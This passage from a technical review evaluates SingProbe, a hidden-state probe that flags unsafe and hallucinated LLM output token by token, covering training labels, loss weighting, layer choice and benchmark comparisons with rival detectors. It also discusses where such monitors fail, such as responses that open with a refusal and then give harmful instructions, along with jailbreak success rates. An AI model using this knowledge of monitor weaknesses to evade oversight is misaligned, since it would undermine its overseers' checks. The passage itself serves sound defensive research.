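Refusals could also become a shortcut, because they are negative examples for both tasks. The safety data contains refusals of harmful requests, and the hallucination data contains honest refusals to answer. The shared inner layers could learn one feature for refusal-like wording that lowers both scores. That feature would usually work, but it would fail on a response that opens with a refusal and then gives harmful instructions. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a guard model for responses, includes this case in its definition of unsafe text. A builder could add such responses to the training data, along with answers that begin "I'm not certain" and then state something false.

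It is possible to label hallucinations automatically when reference answers are available. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, had Llama-2-7B answer questions from SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. They labelled each response in two ways. The first method applies simple rules:

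- If the response contains a reference answer, it counts as grounded, meaning not hallucinated.
- Otherwise, a small model compares the meaning of the response with the reference answers. A similarity of at least 0.72 counts as grounded.
- If the question has no answer, a phrase such as "not stated" counts as grounded, and any specific claim counts as hallucinated.

The second method uses another language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to judge whether the passage supports the response. The probes train on the judge's labels.

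The rules are easy to run but crude. They count a response containing "1889" as grounded if the reference answer is "18", and "It was not Paris" as grounded if the reference answer is "Paris". A judge can avoid such mistakes but makes others. Salehmohamed and colleagues found that the two methods mostly disagreed on borderline responses, such as paraphrases and partly supported answers. A builder could have human annotators check these responses instead of a random sample.

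Another advantage of their dataset is that the monitored model wrote the responses. SingProbe's training data comes from many sources, and the team gets the hidden states by teacher forcing. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Kelp* that responses from older models or human authors don't reflect what the monitored model would write. The objection seems especially important for hallucination. A model processing another model's mistake may have learned the correct answer, and its hidden states may reflect the conflict, but it may have no correct answer to compare with when the mistake is its own.

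Generating new responses for every monitored model is more work, and storing the hidden states takes a lot of space. Salehmohamed and colleagues saved all 32 layers for up to 96 tokens, which takes about 25 megabytes per response, or roughly 375 gigabytes for 15,000 responses. Saving only three layers would reduce this to about 35 gigabytes.

### Balancing the three losses

SingProbe's total loss is a weighted sum of the losses for query intent, response safety and hallucination:

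L = w_q · L_query + w_s · L_safety + w_h · L_hallu

The weights change during training so that the task with the highest recent loss gets the most attention. For each task, the team keeps a running average of the loss, equal to 0.9 times the previous average plus 0.1 times the latest loss. The weight is then

w = base weight × (the task's running loss / the mean of the three running losses)

Suppose the running losses are 0.2 for query intent, 0.3 for safety and 0.7 for hallucination, and the base weights are all 1. The mean is 0.4, so the weights are 0.5, 0.75 and 1.75. If the latest losses equal the running averages, hallucination accounts for 79% of the total loss, up from 58% with equal weights. Averaging prevents sudden jumps. If one difficult batch raised the hallucination loss from 0.7 to 1.7, its running average would rise only to 0.8.

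According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, this rule preserves the overall size of the loss because the three ratios average to 1. But the weighted total in this example is 1.55, compared with 1.2 under equal weights, because the largest weight multiplies the largest loss.

A more serious problem is that a task's loss may be high because its labels are wrong, not because it needs more training. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, even the best possible probe can't get its expected loss below about 0.33. With 2% wrong, the limit is about 0.10. A task with noisy labels could therefore keep a high weight throughout training, at the expense of the other tasks. The losses also aren't fully comparable, since the query loss combines several terms. A builder should compare this rule with fixed weights before adopting it. Training two separate probes avoids the issue.

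### One label for a whole response

Most safety and hallucination datasets give one label per response, but the monitor needs a score at every token. The simplest solution is to copy the response's label to every token and average the losses. This works badly when only part of the response is harmful. If a response contains 100 tokens of harmless chemistry followed by 50 tokens of instructions for making a weapon, all 150 tokens get the label "unsafe".

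Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that when a harmful and a harmless response begin with the same text, the shared tokens have identical hidden states but opposite labels. The combined loss at each of these tokens is −ln(p) − ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5. The probe therefore learns to predict a 50% risk for harmless text.

SingProbe deals with this by giving more weight to tokens that the probe already considers risky. For a token with predicted risk p, the weight is proportional to

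exp(β · p / T)

and the weights in each response add up to 1. T is the temperature, and a lower value concentrates the weight on fewer tokens. β ranges from 0 to 1 and controls how strongly the weighting applies. The team sets it to the standard deviation of the predicted risks in the current batch divided by a constant, τ, with a maximum of 1. Early in training, when the probe gives most tokens similar scores, β is near 0 and the loss is close to a plain average. The weighting becomes stronger as the scores spread out.

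The following table shows three tokens with predicted risks of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, at a temperature of 0.2. The last two columns give each token's loss before weighting.

| Predicted risk | Weight with β = 0 | Weight with β = 1 | Loss if the response is positive | Loss if the response is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

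If the response is unsafe or hallucinated, the plain average gives a loss of 1.61, nearly all of it from the two low-risk tokens. Training would push their scores up, even if they are harmless. With full weighting, the loss falls to 0.34 and training pushes these scores up much less. If the response is safe or correct, weighting raises the loss from 0.61 to 1.52, almost all of it from the false peak at the third token.

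The shared opening also gets a more useful training signal. In a harmless three-token response where every token has a risk of 0.1, each token has a weight of one third, about 12 times the weight of a low-risk token in the table's example. The harmless response therefore has much more influence than the table's example on how the probe scores the opening. The loss also fits how SingProbe scores a finished response, since max-pooling depends on the same high-scoring tokens that the weighting emphasises.

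However, the probe's own predictions determine which tokens it learns from. If it starts to score an alarming but harmless word highly in unsafe responses, that word gets more weight, and training pushes its score still higher. Only negative examples containing the same word can correct this. The contrastive pairs provide such examples for safety. The hallucination data, as described, has no such pairs, which matters more under this loss than under a plain average. The team doesn't report its values for T and τ, so a builder would have to tune them.

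### Other ways to train token scores

One alternative is to obtain finer labels. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, the developers of Qwen3Guard-Stream generate several continuations from each token in a response and calculate the share that are unsafe. The report also says that a language model then checks the resulting labels, and it criticises the amount of computation the method requires. With eight continuations per token, for example, a 300-token response would require 2,400 continuations, each of which needs a safety judgement.

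The share of unsafe continuations also measures how likely a response is to become unsafe, which is different from whether the text so far is harmful. "Sure, here are the steps" may often lead to harmful instructions, but it contains nothing harmful. A label based on this share is useful for stopping a response early, but it would be misleading for marking the harmful passage.

Another streaming monitor, SCM, also trains on token labels, according to the survey of streaming safeguards in *NExT-Guard* (2026). These labels can be unreliable too. Ant Group's team found substantial noise in FineHarm, a dataset in which a language model labels whole sentences and a rule then marks the content words in the harmful ones. The team argues that a single word often has no stable safety label outside its context.

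Hallucinations are sometimes easier to locate, because the error may be a specific name or date. Liang and Wang train on long answers in which Claude 4 Sonnet identified people, organisations, places, dates and citations, searched the web for each one, and labelled it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. Their loss gives extra weight to tokens that are hard to classify, scores each name or date as a unit, and discourages high scores across the whole response. These labels mark where the error is, but they don't cover false claims that don't depend on a name or date, such as a statement that an unsafe drug is harmless.

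The other methods keep one label per response and change the loss. Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, use a weighting similar to SingProbe's but apply it to logits, the raw scores before the sigmoid function. At their temperature of 1, a token with risk p gets a weight proportional to p / (1 − p). Risks of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 would give weights of about 0.03, 0.03 and 0.95, almost the same as SingProbe's.

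They also average the logits over the latest 16 tokens during training. If 15 tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8, the average is about −1.4, which corresponds to a risk of 0.20. Without averaging, that one token would have a risk above 0.999. In their tests, the weighting and the averaging each reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, and using both reduced it most.

The averaging could make hallucinations harder to detect, because the error may be only a few tokens long. If a wrong date takes up three tokens with logits of 4 and the other 13 tokens have logits of −2, the average logit corresponds to a risk of only 0.29. A joint monitor that uses this method probably needs a shorter window for hallucination than for safety.

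Ant Group's team argues that weighting by logits can amplify noise at the start of training, because an untrained probe may give an arbitrary token a very high score. SingProbe's β makes this less likely when early scores are similar. But β measures only the spread of the scores, so widely scattered random scores would still turn the weighting on. A simpler precaution is to set the final classifier's weights to zero before training, as *HaloGuard 2.0* does. Every token then starts with a risk of 0.5 and a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so both methods would begin with equal weights. In Ant Group's comparison on the same data and architecture, the two losses produced average F1 scores for response safety within 0.01 of each other.

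Kelp's loss is instead based on assumptions about the order of events. Li and colleagues train the probe to score the first ten tokens of every response as harmless and the last ten to match the response's label. For the tokens in between, one term discourages frequent changes in the harm score, and another is meant to discourage it from falling. The probe also has a small memory that it updates at every token, so evidence of harm can build up gradually. Li and colleagues chose this approach because a probe trained only on the last token tends to raise the alarm late, and nothing in its training prevents false alarms on earlier tokens.

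These assumptions suit a safety monitor that stops the response at the first sign of harm. They fail if the harm starts in the first ten tokens, and Ant Group's team found that most unsafe responses in existing datasets turn harmful near the beginning. They suit hallucination even less, because a false sentence may come between two true ones, and a score that can't fall won't show which sentence was wrong. If a wrong answer has exactly ten tokens, the loss labels every token as both harmless and hallucinated. The formula for the term meant to penalise falling scores also seems to have a sign error. If the formula refers to the harm score, it penalises rises instead, and reversing the subtraction would fix this.

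Li and Xue (2026), in *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*, use top-K pooling, which applies a weighted loss to only the K highest token scores in a response. With K = 3, a 200-token response would train the probe through only three tokens. These are the tokens the probe scores as most harmful, so in a safe response they are the most likely false alarms. Li and Xue adopted this method after a language-model agent had tried 177 changes to the training setup and accepted 11.

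Li and Xue take all their training labels from one guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. This makes labelling cheap, but the probe also learns the guard's mistakes. The test labels come from the same guard, so the F1 of 0.94 for one of their probes measures agreement with the guard, not accuracy. They therefore describe the probe as a substitute for the guard that uses less compute, and found it less accurate than guard models when they tested it on human labels. A builder could use the same approach for hallucination by training on the outputs of a detector that can look up evidence.

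### Choosing layers for two tasks

Ant Group's team tested versions of SingProbe that read one, two, three, five or eight layers, with the same architecture and training method. The single-layer version read the final layer. The table below compares it with the three-layer version, which became the default. The last column gives the share of the gap between the single-layer AUC and a perfect score of 1 that the three-layer version closed.

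| Task | AUC with one layer | AUC with three layers | Gain | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.7750 | 0.7963 | 0.0213 | 9% |
| Response safety | 0.9648 | 0.9677 | 0.0029 | 8% |
| Response safety, streaming tests | 0.9767 | 0.9823 | 0.0056 | 24% |

The team concludes that using several layers helps hallucination detection more clearly than response safety, possibly because the final layer captures less of the information relevant to hallucination. The absolute gains support this, but response safety had much less room to improve, and the extra layers closed a similar share of the gap for both tasks. In the streaming tests, they closed a larger share for safety than for hallucination. The safety gains are small enough that a builder would need repeated training runs to rule out chance.

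Reading more than three layers added little. With eight layers, the AUC for hallucination rose only to 0.7988. For a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, going from three layers to eight would increase the probe's input from 12,288 to 32,768 numbers per token.

The test also changed two things at once, because moving from one layer to three gave the probe its first access to the middle of the model. A single well-chosen middle layer might have done as well as three. For safety, there is some evidence that one layer can be enough. Li and Xue tested layers one at a time in an 8-billion-parameter model and found that performance rose sharply between layers 18 and 21, then levelled off. At layer 21, a small neural network probe had an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.89 for a linear probe.

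Cunningham and colleagues found a larger benefit from additional layers. Their linear safety probe worked best when it read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, with jailbreaks succeeding about 1.4% of the time. Several differences from Ant Group's test could explain this. A linear probe can't combine features as flexibly as an attention block, so it may need more inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also tested on deliberate attacks, with a threshold that refused only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide a difference at such a strict setting.

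Salehmohamed and colleagues found that probes using attention across layers and tokens predicted hallucination better than simpler neural networks did, which provides some independent support for combining layers. But the simplest of these networks averaged all layers and tokens before making a prediction, which discards a lot of information. So the advantage may come partly from the more powerful design rather than from access to several layers.

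These results favour choosing layers separately for each task, even if one probe produces both scores. A builder can start with one middle layer for safety and three spread-out layers for hallucination, then add layers only if they help on validation data.

The comparison between layers should use the false-positive rate that the monitor will have in practice. Liang and Wang do something similar, judging each candidate layer by its recall at a false-positive rate of 10%. To avoid training a probe on every layer, they use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next layer to try based on the results so far. Saving the hidden states in advance also speeds up the search. Li and Xue saved the hidden states from three layers for 10,000 training examples, which reduced the time per trial from about seven minutes to between one and three.

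## How accurately it detects hallucination compared with dedicated detectors

In Ant Group's tests, SingProbe beats three dedicated hallucination detectors on average. Its lead is clear on answers generated by the model it monitors, but almost disappears when Ling-3.0-flash, Ant Group's 124-billion-parameter model, processes responses it didn't generate. Accuracy is modest in both cases. With Ling-3.0-flash, SingProbe's average AUC is 0.80 on those responses and 0.73 on the model's own answers.

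### How SAPLMA, DRIFT and HaMI work

The three rival detectors also train small classifiers on hidden states, but they use different tokens. SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reads the last token's hidden state at one layer. That state can carry information about the whole of a short sentence, but in a long answer it may retain little trace of a wrong date 200 tokens earlier. Ant Group's team tested two versions of SAPLMA, one given raw text and the other given the text formatted as a response.

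Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, treat hallucination detection as predicting whether the model can answer a question correctly. They ask the model a question, have GPT-4o compare its answer with a reference answer, and train a detector to predict GPT-4o's verdict. The detector passes the hidden states of all tokens at one intermediate layer through a small transformer and combines the outputs into a single score. It can run on the question alone, before the model has written anything, or on the question and answer together.

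They chose an intermediate layer because they expect the last layers to discard signs of uncertainty that don't help the model pick the next token. Their results fit this explanation. With the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, AUC on one set of questions peaked around layer 20 and then declined.

*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) introduces HaMI, a method that searches for the few tokens that reveal a hallucination. A small network scores every token, and training uses only the highest scores in each answer. In the configuration that *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) describes, these are the top 10%, or 4 tokens in a 40-token answer. Training widens the gap between the top scores of hallucinated answers and those of correct answers. An additional loss term keeps the scores of neighbouring tokens similar.

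HaMI concentrates on high-scoring tokens, much like SingProbe's weighted loss. The full version of HaMI also adds an estimate of the model's uncertainty to the hidden states, but Ant Group's team doesn't specify which version it ran.

### Responses from other writers

In the teacher-forced test, the Ling models read existing responses from six benchmarks. The benchmarks date from 2022 to 2024, so none of the responses came from the Ling models. The benchmarks also define hallucination differently.

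| Benchmark | What counts as a hallucination | Who wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|
| FactCHD | A claim that conflicts with known facts | ChatGPT |
| FaithDial | A reply that the supplied Wikipedia text doesn't support | People |
| FAVA | A factual error, such as a wrong name or an invented claim | Language models |
| RAGTruth | A claim that the supplied source contradicts or doesn't support | Language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 |
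| SHROOM | Output that the input or reference text doesn't support | Models for translation, paraphrasing and writing definitions |
| WikiBio | A false statement in a biography | GPT-3 |

The table below compares SingProbe with DRIFT, the competing detector with the best average on both Ling models. Ling-3.0-tiny has 7.9 billion parameters. The last column gives the lowest and highest AUC among the 29 models for which Ant Group released a probe.

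| Benchmark | SingProbe, tiny | DRIFT, tiny | SingProbe, flash | DRIFT, flash | SingProbe, 29 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCHD | 0.7819 | 0.7566 | 0.8308 | 0.7972 | 0.7418–0.8423 |
| FaithDial | 0.9529 | 0.9030 | 0.9498 | 0.9115 | 0.9426–0.9583 |
| FAVA | 0.5802 | 0.5871 | 0.5996 | 0.6577 | 0.5581–0.6561 |
| RAGTruth | 0.6980 | 0.6771 | 0.7282 | 0.7657 | 0.6124–0.7736 |
| SHROOM | 0.6946 | 0.6736 | 0.7314 | 0.7266 | 0.6487–0.7799 |
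| WikiBio | 0.9515 | 0.8477 | 0.9674 | 0.9414 | 0.8660–0.9738 |
| Average | 0.7765 | 0.7408 | 0.8012 | 0.8000 | 0.7480–0.8170 |

On tiny, SingProbe's average is 0.036 higher than DRIFT's, and almost half of that lead comes from WikiBio. On flash, SingProbe's lead is 0.0012. SingProbe scores highest of all the detectors on FactCHD, FaithDial and SHROOM, DRIFT scores highest on FAVA and RAGTruth, and the response-formatted SAPLMA narrowly leads on WikiBio.

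SingProbe's lead of 0.0012 over DRIFT is too small to show that it is more accurate. For a benchmark with 500 hallucinated and 500 faithful responses, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.014 from the choice of examples alone. Part of this error cancels out when two detectors score the same responses, but retraining a probe adds more variation. In the *SingProbe Technical Report*'s layer test, the standard three-layer probe has a hallucination AUC of 0.7963, which is 0.0049 below SingProbe's 0.8012. That gap is about four times the lead over DRIFT, but the team doesn't state whether the layer test used flash and the same six benchmarks, so the two figures may not be comparable.

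RAGTruth is the most relevant benchmark for a system that answers from retrieved documents, and SingProbe does not do especially well on it. With flash, SingProbe's AUC is 0.7282, which is below DRIFT's and below the 0.7538 of the response-formatted SAPLMA. A larger language model doesn't reliably help, since SingProbe's AUC falls from 0.7266 with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to 0.6770 with the 397-billion-parameter one.

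FAVA is harder still. SingProbe's best result on it among the 29 models is 0.6561, and several are below 0.6, not much better than guessing. An average that includes FaithDial and WikiBio, where most scores are above 0.9, hides this weakness.

The FaithDial scores barely change with model size. The AUC is 0.9532 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.9475 for GLM-5.3, which is more than 1,000 times as large. A probe that relied on the model's factual knowledge should do better with a model that knows more. However, FaithDial tests only whether a supplied text supports a reply, which a small model may be able to judge. People produced the benchmark's faithful replies by rewriting unfaithful ones, so the probe may also be detecting a style common to the rewrites.

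Average results across all six benchmarks improve slowly with model size, from a low of 0.7480 for Qwen3.5-0.8B to a high of 0.8170 for GLM-5.3. Moving from tiny to flash improved DRIFT by 0.059 and SingProbe by 0.025. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a builder with a large model can't assume that SingProbe's lead on tiny will carry over.

### The monitored model's own answers

In the free-generation test, the Ling models answered questions from seven datasets. Another language model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, judged the answers, and those it judged wrong counted as hallucinations.

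The datasets cover very different tasks. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge across many fields, NQ-Open contains factual questions that people typed into Google, and SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks, and GSM8K and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems.

| Dataset | SingProbe, tiny | Best rival, tiny | SingProbe, flash | Best rival, flash |
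|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | 0.6032 | 0.6695 (SAPLMA) | 0.7353 | 0.6799 (SAPLMA) |
| BBH | 0.5891 | 0.6767 (SAPLMA) | 0.4884 | 0.5843 (SAPLMA) |
| GSM8K | 0.7328 | 0.6446 (DRIFT) | 0.7702 | 0.6495 (SAPLMA) |
| MATH-500 | 0.7292 | 0.5448 (SAPLMA) | 0.7900 | 0.6348 (DRIFT) |
| NQ-Open | 0.8136 | 0.7482 (DRIFT) | 0.7792 | 0.7125 (SAPLMA) |
| SQuAD | 0.6009 | 0.6180 (DRIFT) | 0.8597 | 0.7420 (DRIFT) |
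| TruthfulQA | 0.6813 | 0.7229 (DRIFT) | 0.6668 | 0.6699 (SAPLMA) |

SingProbe averages 0.7271 on flash and 0.6786 on tiny. DRIFT again has the best average among the rivals, at 0.6546 and 0.6316. SingProbe leads on five of the seven datasets on flash but only three on tiny. Ant Group's team describes the advantage as consistent on both models, but this is true only of the averages.

The two mathematics datasets account for much of SingProbe's lead over DRIFT. Without them, SingProbe averages 0.706 on flash and DRIFT averages 0.666, which cuts the lead from 0.073 to 0.040. On tiny, removing them puts DRIFT ahead, 0.667 to 0.658. Bhatnagar and colleagues write that DRIFT can detect errors caused by missing knowledge but not errors of logic, so the mathematics datasets test it on a task that its developers don't claim it can do.

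Answer length could explain part of SingProbe's success, though the probe may also detect faulty reasoning. Suppose that each token in a correct answer has a 0.1% chance of an unusually high score, independently of the other tokens. A 100-token answer then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such score, and a 1,000-token answer has about a 63% chance. If a model writes more on problems it is likely to get wrong, max-pooling will tend to give its wrong answers higher scores even if the probe has learned nothing about mathematics. Comparing SingProbe with a baseline that ranks answers by length alone would show how much this matters.

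On BBH, SingProbe's AUC with flash is 0.4884, so its scores don't help identify wrong answers. With tiny, it does worse than all the other detectors. BBH combines tasks with different formats, and the scores may vary more between tasks than between right and wrong answers to the same task. Separate results for each task would show whether this is the cause. Either way, the good results in mathematics don't extend to reasoning in general.

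Errors in the labels add more uncertainty. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge mislabels 2% of all its answers. The judge would then mark 49 of the 50 wrong answers as wrong, along with 19 correct ones. A detector with a true AUC of 0.80 would have a measured AUC of about 0.72, because more than a quarter of the answers labelled as wrong are correct. Random mistakes like these lower every detector's score, which makes the ranking less certain but doesn't favour SingProbe. The same Qwen model labelled some of SingProbe's safety training data, but the *SingProbe Technical Report* doesn't say that it labelled any of the hallucination training data.

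The team also doesn't report how many answers were wrong in each dataset, and the precision of the AUCs depends on that number. MATH-500 has only 500 problems. If flash got 25 of them wrong, an AUC of 0.79 would have a standard error of about 0.055. SingProbe's 0.155 lead on that dataset would probably still be too large to attribute to chance, but a difference like the 0.003 on TruthfulQA is too small to show which detector is better.

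### Whether the rivals had an equal chance

For response safety, Ant Group's team retrained three competing methods with the same data, language model and probe architecture as SingProbe. The team doesn't describe doing this for hallucination, so SingProbe's lead on hallucination could come from its training data, three layers, attention block, loss or joint training. A builder who copies only one of these can't tell how much of the lead to expect.

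An evaluator's setup can affect a competing detector's measured accuracy as much as the detector's design does. Formatting the text as a response instead of feeding it in raw raised SAPLMA's teacher-forced average from 0.6736 to 0.7367 on tiny and from 0.7172 to 0.7740 on flash. On WikiBio with tiny, its AUC rose from 0.6294 to 0.9133. Both average gains are larger than SingProbe's lead over DRIFT on the same benchmarks.

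DRIFT involves similar choices. In Bhatnagar and colleagues' own tests, reading the answer as well as the question raised the average AUC from 0.81 to 0.85. Ant Group's team doesn't specify which mode it used, which layer it read or what data it trained DRIFT on. Its description of the rival methods also includes "training-free NTK-based scoring", which uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how networks learn. None of the three detectors fits this description as published, because all of them require training. Either the description is wrong or the team used a version that differs from the published one.

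Other papers give some idea of how well the rival detectors perform with suitable training. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained and tested SAPLMA separately on each of four datasets, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. SAPLMA's AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 and averaged 0.76. In Ant Group's free-generation test, the better version of SAPLMA averaged 0.61 on tiny and 0.64 on flash. SQuAD is the only dataset in both tests. SAPLMA's AUC on it was 0.69 to 0.72 in *ICR Probe*, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 on tiny and 0.72 to 0.73 on flash in Ant Group's test. Ant Group's low averages therefore partly reflect harder datasets, but weaker training may also have contributed.

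On NQ-Open, Ant Group's team measured an AUC of 0.75 for DRIFT on tiny and 0.69 on flash. Bhatnagar and colleagues again report higher figures, 0.84 to 0.88, for three other models on Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open. They trained DRIFT on other questions from the same dataset, which is easier than moving to a new one, but most results stayed between 0.75 and 0.93 even when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. SingProbe's results on NQ-Open, 0.81 and 0.78, are also below DRIFT's published figures. The language models and judges differ, so this doesn't show that DRIFT is better than SingProbe, but it raises doubts about whether Ant Group's team tested DRIFT at its best.

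The most important missing result for a joint monitor is the score of a SingProbe trained only on hallucination. The joint probe scores 0.80, so a score of 0.83 would suggest that combining the tasks makes hallucination detection worse, while 0.77 would suggest that the safety labels help. The published comparisons with SAPLMA, DRIFT and HaMI can't isolate this effect because those detectors differ from SingProbe in several ways.

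The hallucination tests also leave out two measurements that the team made for safety. The first is token-level accuracy. SingProbe returns a hallucination score for every token, but all its published hallucination AUCs are for whole responses. A probe could correctly flag a biography as containing an error and still give its highest score to the wrong sentence. RAGTruth would be a suitable test because it marks the unsupported words in each response. Until someone runs such a test, no published evidence would support an interface that uses these scores to highlight suspect words.

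SingProbe's false-positive rate of about 0.01% on harmless text with flash is for the safety score, and the team reports no equivalent for hallucination. At an AUC of 0.73, the number of false alarms can vary widely depending on the threshold and the shape of the score distributions.

### Detectors that compare several answers

All the rivals in Ant Group's tests read hidden states. Other methods look only at what the model writes. Semantic entropy, one of the best known, asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. If a share p of the answers falls into each group, the entropy is

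H = −Σ p · ln(p)

Suppose the model answers ten times. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If six give one answer, three give another and one gives a third, it is about 0.90. High entropy suggests the model is guessing, but a model that repeats the same mistake ten times also has an entropy of 0.

Bhatnagar and colleagues compared DRIFT, a trained probe, with semantic entropy, which relies on repeated sampling, on four question-answering datasets and three models with up to 7 billion parameters. DRIFT had the higher AUC in all 12 combinations when it could read the answer, averaging 0.85 compared with 0.76, and in 11 of the 12 when it could read only the question. This is good evidence that a trained probe can beat repeated sampling on short factual questions while adding almost no computation to generating a single answer. But the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples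 from each dataset, and semantic entropy needs none. Bhatnagar and colleagues also picked the best layer for each combination, which may make the probe look slightly better than it would on new data.

SingProbe beat DRIFT, but that doesn't show it would also beat semantic entropy. DRIFT's comparisons with SingProbe and with semantic entropy used different language models and different training data, and DRIFT did much better in one than in the other. Comparing SingProbe with semantic entropy directly would require running semantic entropy on the Ling models.

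A variant that uses less compute trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states, so it needs no repeated sampling once the probe is trained. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, these semantic entropy probes had an average AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.76 for SAPLMA, which is trained directly on correct and incorrect answers. SAPLMA did better in most cases, although the semantic entropy probes did slightly better on two of the four datasets with Llama-3-8B.

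Zhang and colleagues' own detector, the ICR Probe, measures how hidden states change between layers. At each layer, it compares the tokens the model attends to with the direction the hidden state moves. If the two match closely, the layer is mostly combining information from the text. If they differ, it is probably adding more knowledge stored in the model's weights. The probe averages this measure over the tokens, so its input is one number per layer instead of thousands.

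The ICR Probe has only about 16,000 parameters, but it averaged 0.79 and beat SAPLMA in 10 of 12 combinations. A builder could test the probe's measure as an extra input to a hallucination probe, but it needs the model's attention weights, which many fast serving systems don't store.

Ant Group's team also leaves out detectors that read a source document and a response together. These detectors can check each claim against the source directly, whereas a hidden-state probe depends on whatever comparison the monitored model made. The team ran Granite Guardian, which can also check groundedness, in its safety tests but not in its hallucination tests. SingProbe's AUC on RAGTruth with flash was 0.73, so anyone monitoring a document-based assistant should also test a detector that reads both texts.

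### How much the question alone predicts

A probe can estimate hallucination risk before the model starts writing. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) trained a probe on the prompt's hidden states. The probe takes a weighted average of these states across the prompt's tokens and learns how much weight to give each one.

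Miftakhova and Zaytsev also changed the training labels. Most probes learn from one answer per question, marked right or wrong. They instead had the model answer each question ten times and used the share of wrong answers as the label, so seven wrong answers give a label of 0.7. This distinguishes a question the model nearly always gets wrong from one where it happened to make a mistake. When the probe made its prediction before generation, the new labels raised average AUC by 2 to 3 percentage points on each dataset.

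The following table shows averages over five models with up to 9 billion parameters. The probe in the last column has the same design but reads hidden states from the answer.

| Dataset | AUC from the prompt | AUC from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.780 | 0.823 |
| Natural Questions | 0.729 | 0.733 |
| HotpotQA | 0.650 | 0.715 |

Reading the answer helped most on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts, and added almost nothing on Natural Questions. The HotpotQA results call for caution because several are identical to two decimal places for the old and new labels, which would be surprising if they came from separate training runs. The automatic labels are also imperfect, since an answer counts as correct whenever it contains the reference answer.

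A detector can reach an AUC above 0.7 by recognising difficult questions, without using any information about the answer. Some of SingProbe's free-generation AUC of 0.7271 may also come from question difficulty, because hidden states during the answer still carry information about the question. A score based on difficulty would be useful for warning a user that an answer is risky, but much less useful for finding the false sentence in a long answer or choosing between two answers to the same question. An evaluator can test whether a detector also distinguishes wrong answers from right ones by sampling several answers to each question and checking whether the wrong ones score higher.

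Reading the answer does improve detection on longer tasks. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested DRIFT on partial answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions that require multi-step reasoning. AUC rose by about 5 percentage points as the detector went from reading 5% of the answer to reading all of it. SingProbe's published hallucination results cover only finished responses, so they don't show how accurate its score is partway through, when a runtime monitor would have to decide whether to intervene.

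The question-only results suggest that a joint monitor could also use a small probe on the prompt to send difficult questions to a stronger model or a document search before generation starts. It would then use the hallucination score to check the answers to the remaining questions.

### Why some detectors report much higher scores

Reported results for some recent detectors are far better than SingProbe's. *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports an AUC of up to 0.9855 on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Its detector calculates statistics of the hidden states at many layers, such as their average and spread, and processes them with a neural network. An ensemble of other classifiers, including decision trees, then makes the final prediction.

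The design of the TriviaQA test probably explains some of the difference. For each question, the test pairs the dataset's correct reference answer with a wrong answer from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. A detector could therefore do very well by recognising Gemma's style or the typical length of its answers. In a deployed system, the same model writes both the right and wrong answers, so this clue isn't available.

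Other results on the same two datasets are lower. Zhang and colleagues report AUCs of 0.73 to 0.80 for the ICR Probe on TriviaQA and 0.76 to 0.84 on HaluEval. Bhatnagar and colleagues, who used the monitored model's own right and wrong answers, report 0.89 to 0.94 for DRIFT on TriviaQA. AUCs from the same benchmark are therefore comparable only if the evaluators also used the same language model, the same responses and the same rule for deciding which responses are wrong.

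A builder can make a fair comparison with modest effort by generating answers with the model they plan to monitor, labelling them once and training every candidate detector on them. The candidates should include a SingProbe-style joint probe, the same probe trained only on hallucination, and at least one simple detector such as SAPLMA. Most of the work is generating and labelling the answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* reports training times of 140 seconds for detectors on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 220 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter one, on a single A100 graphics processor.

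## How accurately it detects unsafe content, and how early

SingProbe detects unsafe content much more reliably than it detects hallucination. With Ling-3.0-flash, it does slightly better than the best guard models on finished responses, and on Ant Group's own benchmark it is clearly better at finding the point where a response turns harmful. The evidence is weaker for text that the monitored model writes itself.

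### Finished responses

Ant Group's team tested response safety on eight benchmarks with teacher forcing, and used max-pooling to get one score per response. The table shows average F1 scores from the *SingProbe Technical Report*. The three rows labelled "loss" are rival methods that the team retrained with SingProbe's data and architecture.

| Detector | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| SingProbe on flash | 0.8728 |
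| Constitutional Classifiers++ loss on flash | 0.8652 |
| Kelp loss on flash | 0.8630 |
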